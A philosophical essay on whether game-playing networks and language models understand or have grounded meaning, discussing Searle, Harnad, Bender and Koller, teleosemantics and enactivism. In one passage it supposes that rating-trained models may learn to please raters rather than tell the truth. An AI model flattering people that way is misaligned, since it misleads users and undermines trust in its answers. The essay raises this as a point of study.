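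AlphaZero learned by playing, whereas the table's moves came from somebody else. That difference isn't enough to show understanding, because a program can also learn a lookup table by playing. Q-learning in its simplest form only fills in a table. Noughts and crosses has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, so a Q-learning program can play against an opponent until it has a good estimate for every move in every position, learned entirely from the consequences of its moves.

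Changing the rules so that a player who completes a line loses makes clear what the table lacks. A child will see at once that she should now avoid completing lines, but an agent using the table will keep completing them until it has relearned the entries one by one. AlphaZero would fall somewhere between the two, because if it were given new rules for chess, its search would use them immediately while its network would still evaluate positions by the old ones.

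Winning at a game as large as chess is good evidence of a practical grasp of it. Chess has more than $10^{44}$ possible positions, far too many for any computer to store, so a program that plays well in new ones must have found some regularities. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) make a similar point about language models, which have a limited capacity for memorising and produce text that isn't in their training data.

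The regularities can still be piecemeal. Millière and Buckner cite research suggesting that Othello-GPT reconstructs the board from a list of moves using many local rules that sometimes conflict. KataGo's trouble with rings looks similar.

The argument from winning also doesn't cover people who understand a game but can't play it. A paralysed woman could watch chess on television for years without ever making a move, guessing each move before it appears and then finding out whether she was right. This training would be close to supervised learning. If she later recovers and explains exactly why a certain sacrifice worked, we will conclude that she understood chess all along.

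Defenders of the loop may reply that she tried out moves in her imagination, as Dreamer 4 practised inside its world model, or that she learned about threats and goals as a child, by moving around and wanting things. They may add that even watching television involves action, since she has to move her eyes. All of this may be true without her ever having affected a game of chess. And if imagining moves counts as acting, a supervised network that looks ahead internally, as Leela does, arguably acts too.

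### Searle's room

The best-known argument about aboutness concerns a man who manipulates symbols without knowing what they mean. Searle (1980) made it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, in response to programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out without paying. Such a program answers "no" when asked whether he ate the hamburger, even though that isn't stated in the story. Some researchers concluded that the program understood the story.

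Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to pass out in response to the symbols that come in. People outside regard these as questions and answers, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer following the same rules would do, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

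Researchers at Yale replied that putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and movable limbs would connect its symbols to real hamburgers. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and is still matching symbols by their shapes.

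The robot in this exchange acts but doesn't learn. Suppose that after each batch of symbols, Searle also receives a number on a slip of paper, and he has rules for revising his rule book according to that number. After some years, the robot is very good at hammering nails, but Searle, inside it, still has no idea what a nail is. If his answer works against the original robot, it also works against one trained by RL. We could tell the same story about supervised learning by putting correct answers on the slips, so his argument applies equally to both kinds of training.

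It isn't clear that Searle's answer works, though. One objection is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system might understand. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This is fairly persuasive about conscious comprehension but much less so about aboutness, because a state can be about something without anybody inside the system knowing it. For example, certain neurons in the brain's visual area respond to edges, and most theories treat them as representing edges, though nothing in that area knows what an edge is.

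Searle would say that neurons have the causal powers needed for understanding and programs don't. He allows that other materials might have those powers, and calls this an empirical question. But he doesn't say what the powers are, so we can't test a machine for them.

### A dictionary, an octopus and a recording

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the problem in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's understanding. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find that each definition leads only to more symbols, never to the things they refer to. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He proposed connecting symbols to two kinds of sensory representation, one that preserves an object's shape as the senses receive it and one that picks out the features we use to sort objects into categories. An image classifier learns to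 sort objects by their features through supervised learning, so Harnad's solution requires sensory input but not obviously rewards.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller updated the problem for language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and then starts replying to each person in place of the other. It has never seen a coconut or a tree. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would give itself away if asked, for example, how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, doubt this, because language models often answer such questions plausibly. In their version, the two people may never notice, and the question is whether the octopus's messages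 mean anything apart from the meaning readers give them.

The octopus's replies already affect what the islanders send next, but it still has no contact with the coconuts they write about. If Bender and Koller are right, RL on conversations alone would not produce understanding either, however many turns the conversations had.

Coelho Mollo and Millière have their own thought experiment, which separates having senses from acting. Scientists fit millions of babies with an implant that records everything they sense and every movement they make throughout their lives. A network then learns to predict the next few seconds of such recordings. It has all the sensory connections Harnad could want. For instance, it connects the word "football" with the sight of a pitch, the sound of a kick and the movement of the leg, but it has never kicked anything.

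Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that connecting words to sensory representations can't solve the grounding problem by itself, because it only connects some representations with others. Something else has to make any of them about the world. They also think that sensory recordings differ from text only in degree, by containing more information about the world. A defender of the loop between action and feedback could accept their conclusion and say that the missing ingredient is action, but they think it is correction.

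### Correction as a source of meaning

Their account resembles Dretske's, which is the starting point for Butlin's theory of agency. On both accounts, a state is about something if it carries information about that thing and learning or selection has given it the function of doing so. The function explains how a state can be wrong. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog with a neural state that is usually caused by flies and sometimes by bees. If the state were about whatever causes it, it would be about flies or bees and could never be wrong. If evolution preserved it because it helped frogs catch flies, then it is about flies, and it is wrong when a bee causes it.

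A language model's states can carry information about things the model has never encountered, because people who encountered them wrote the text it was trained on. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to how we think about enriched uranium. Most of us have never been near any, but we can still think about it because we learned about it from people who learned about it from others.

Pre-training gives a model the function of predicting the next token, so its errors are errors about text. If a document says that Paris is in Italy, "Italy" is the right prediction. RL from human ratings can change this when developers tell the raters to prefer true answers. A false answer is then an error by the standard used to train the model, even if it was a likely continuation of the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that such a model can have states about the world without a body or senses, though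 they say they are not claiming that it understands anything.

The standard of truth in the feedback matters here, rather than the use of RL, because developers could train the model on the same ratings without RL and the same standard would apply. Another of their examples involves no reward. Researchers gave GPT-3 the names of some colours with the codes that produce them on a screen, then asked for the codes of other colours. Whether the answer is right depends on the colour, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think a function concerning the world can arise even within a single prompt.

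Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that this kind of theory only adds another description to the list. Language can give us concepts about grounding, but those concepts are not grounding itself. That is true, but we can still use a description of grounding to identify which systems are grounded, just as we can use a description of digestion to identify which animals have stomachs.

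A more serious difficulty is that training history may not settle what a state is about. Raters reward answers they believe to be true, but also some they merely like. A model trained on their ratings might therefore have the function of giving true answers or of pleasing raters, just as the frog's state might be about flies or about small dark moving things.

The same difficulty arises with winning and losing, although they seem to provide a cleaner standard. Any Go player would say that KataGo's high estimates of its chances were wrong when an attacker was about to capture its ring of stones. But KataGo had learned to make those estimates from games against itself, and a copy of KataGo might well have failed to finish the capture. If the estimates were about such games, they may have been correct.

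The supervised chess network has a similar problem because it was trained to match Stockfish's scores. When Stockfish scores a position wrongly and the network gives the same score, the network has done what training selected it to do. Its scores may therefore be about Stockfish's evaluation rather than about who is winning. However, this problem affects only the final score. If the network has an internal state that correlates with attacks on the king, that state helps predict Stockfish's score because the king is under attack. On a theory of this kind, the state is about the board, as it would be in AlphaZero.

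### What a bishop could refer to

A board game may seem a poor place to look for grounding, because its pieces don't refer to anything outside the game. A bishop is whatever starts on the bishop's square and moves diagonally, so a bottle cap can replace a lost one.

Some philosophers think that meaning can consist entirely of such relations. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Piantadosi and Hill that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful, though no such machine exists, because of how the concept connects with others. Coelho Mollo and Millière reject this as a general theory but allow that it may hold for words such as "and" and "or". It could also hold for "bishop" in chess. If so, a network that has fully learned how bishops move has learned all there is to know about what a bishop is, whether it learned by playing or from lists of moves.

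But a particular chess position exists outside the network. Even if the board is stored only in a computer's memory, whether a bishop is on a certain square is a fact that the network's internal state can get wrong. Researchers can therefore use chess to test whether a network has internal states about a position and about what follows from it.

Millière and Buckner describe a way to test for such errors. If a language model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers can check whether a probe reads the subject as plural in the model's activations. If it does, they shift the activations towards the singular. If the verb then becomes singular too, the model probably made its mistake because it had represented the subject wrongly. The same could be tried on KataGo. If its activations mark a doomed ring as safe, and changing them makes KataGo defend the ring, we would have good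 reason to say that it was wrong about the ring. The test would work equally well on a network trained by supervised learning.

Chess can't show how a system gets from symbols to things that no rule book defines. The rules define a bishop completely, but no list of facts fully captures what a coconut is. Engineers also solve half of Harnad's problem for a chess program when they connect its inputs to the board. AlphaZero's success is therefore little evidence of whether a language model's word "coconut" is about coconuts. Millière and Buckner report that Coelho Mollo and Millière now suggest, more speculatively, that pre-training on a board game could provide the right history under certain conditions. Even then, the system would only have a history of being right about the game.

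### Having something at stake

Philosophers in the enactive tradition would say that none of these systems has the right kind of history, because nothing matters to a system of this kind. In their view, minds arise from the activity by which living things keep themselves alive.

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) give three conditions for agency. A system must produce or sustain itself, so that a definite thing does the acting. Its norms must come from this process, because the process makes some things good for the system and others bad. And the system must be the source of its exchanges with its surroundings, changing those exchanges to suit its norms.

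Their example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The bacterium builds its own membrane and the chemical network inside. Sugar is good for it because it needs sugar to keep building them, and poison is bad for it because poison breaks down the membrane. By swimming, the bacterium changes what it encounters. A hospital patient also benefits when a nurse turns them over, but the patient hasn't acted.

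According to Barandiaran and Almendros, language models fail the first two conditions because people build and maintain them, and developers choose the function that training minimises. The models partly fail the third because they wait for a prompt, although a program that lets them continue on their own brings them closer to meeting it. AlphaZero fails for the same reasons. Losing games does not harm it or threaten its existence. This account therefore separates bacteria from both RL and supervised systems.

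Rafiee and Sutton find that reinforcement learning partly resembles enactive views. They ask whether a system evaluates its own behaviour and whether it sets the standard for that evaluation, two questions that people often treat as one.

| System | Does it evaluate its own behaviour? | Where does the standard come from? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | No, it needs labels | People |
| Classical planning | Only by checking whether it has met fixed conditions | People |
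| Automatic control, as in a thermostat | Yes, by its present distance from a target | People |
| RL | Yes, by what its behaviour leads to over time | People, through the reward |
| A living thing, on the enactive view | Yes | Its own need to keep itself going |

Sutton, one of RL's founders, accepts the last two rows. He told Patel that a reward gives an agent a goal and so makes its actions right or wrong. Here he and Rafiee describe that reward as an external standard and say that AI isn't yet fully autonomous in the enactive sense. They mention methods that reward a system for improving its own predictions, which moves part of the standard inside the system.

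The first row is harder to accept for a trained network. The supervised chess transformer chooses its moves by evaluating what each would lead to, and needs no labels to do this. But it can't discover from the result that its estimates were wrong, and neither can AlphaZero once engineers have frozen its weights.

It is also unclear why having something at stake should matter for understanding. A patient on life support can understand chess. Rafiee and Sutton suggest that stakes matter because any two situations resemble each other in countless ways, and an agent's needs determine which resemblances are relevant. This seems right, but in chess the aim of winning is enough to determine what is relevant. AlphaZero learned which features of a position matter by being trained to win, though nothing happens to it when it loses. The enactive argument is stronger for a system that has to cope with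 the world at large, where nobody can write down in advance what counts as success.

### Conscious comprehension

Someone might accept that AlphaZero has a practical grasp of chess and internal states that represent the board, and still feel that it doesn't really understand the game, because it has no experience of seeing why a move works. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Leading theories of consciousness require features that these models seem to lack, such as feedback loops that maintain internal states, or a "global workspace" that makes information from specialised parts of the system available to all of it. Others think that consciousness depends on processes in living bodies, in which case no program on a silicon chip is likely to have it.

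Learning in a loop makes no direct difference on any of these views. The Sokoban network keeps an internal state from one move to the next because its designers built it that way, and they could have trained the same design on records of a skilled player. Learning by trial and error doesn't make a silicon chip any more alive. Reward in these systems is a poor analogue of pleasure, because it is a number that a training program uses to adjust weights, and a frozen network plays just as well without it.

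How much this matters depends on whether understanding requires consciousness. Searle ties the two closely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the alternative, on which a program might understand something without being conscious, and a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language. If that is right, doubts about a system's consciousness are no reason to deny that it has a practical grasp of chess or has states that are about the board.

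The public seems to go by other evidence. In a survey that Millière and Buckner cite, 67 per cent of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and those who used it more often attributed more. A similar result for AlphaZero seems very unlikely because it can't hold a conversation, even though it learned entirely by acting.
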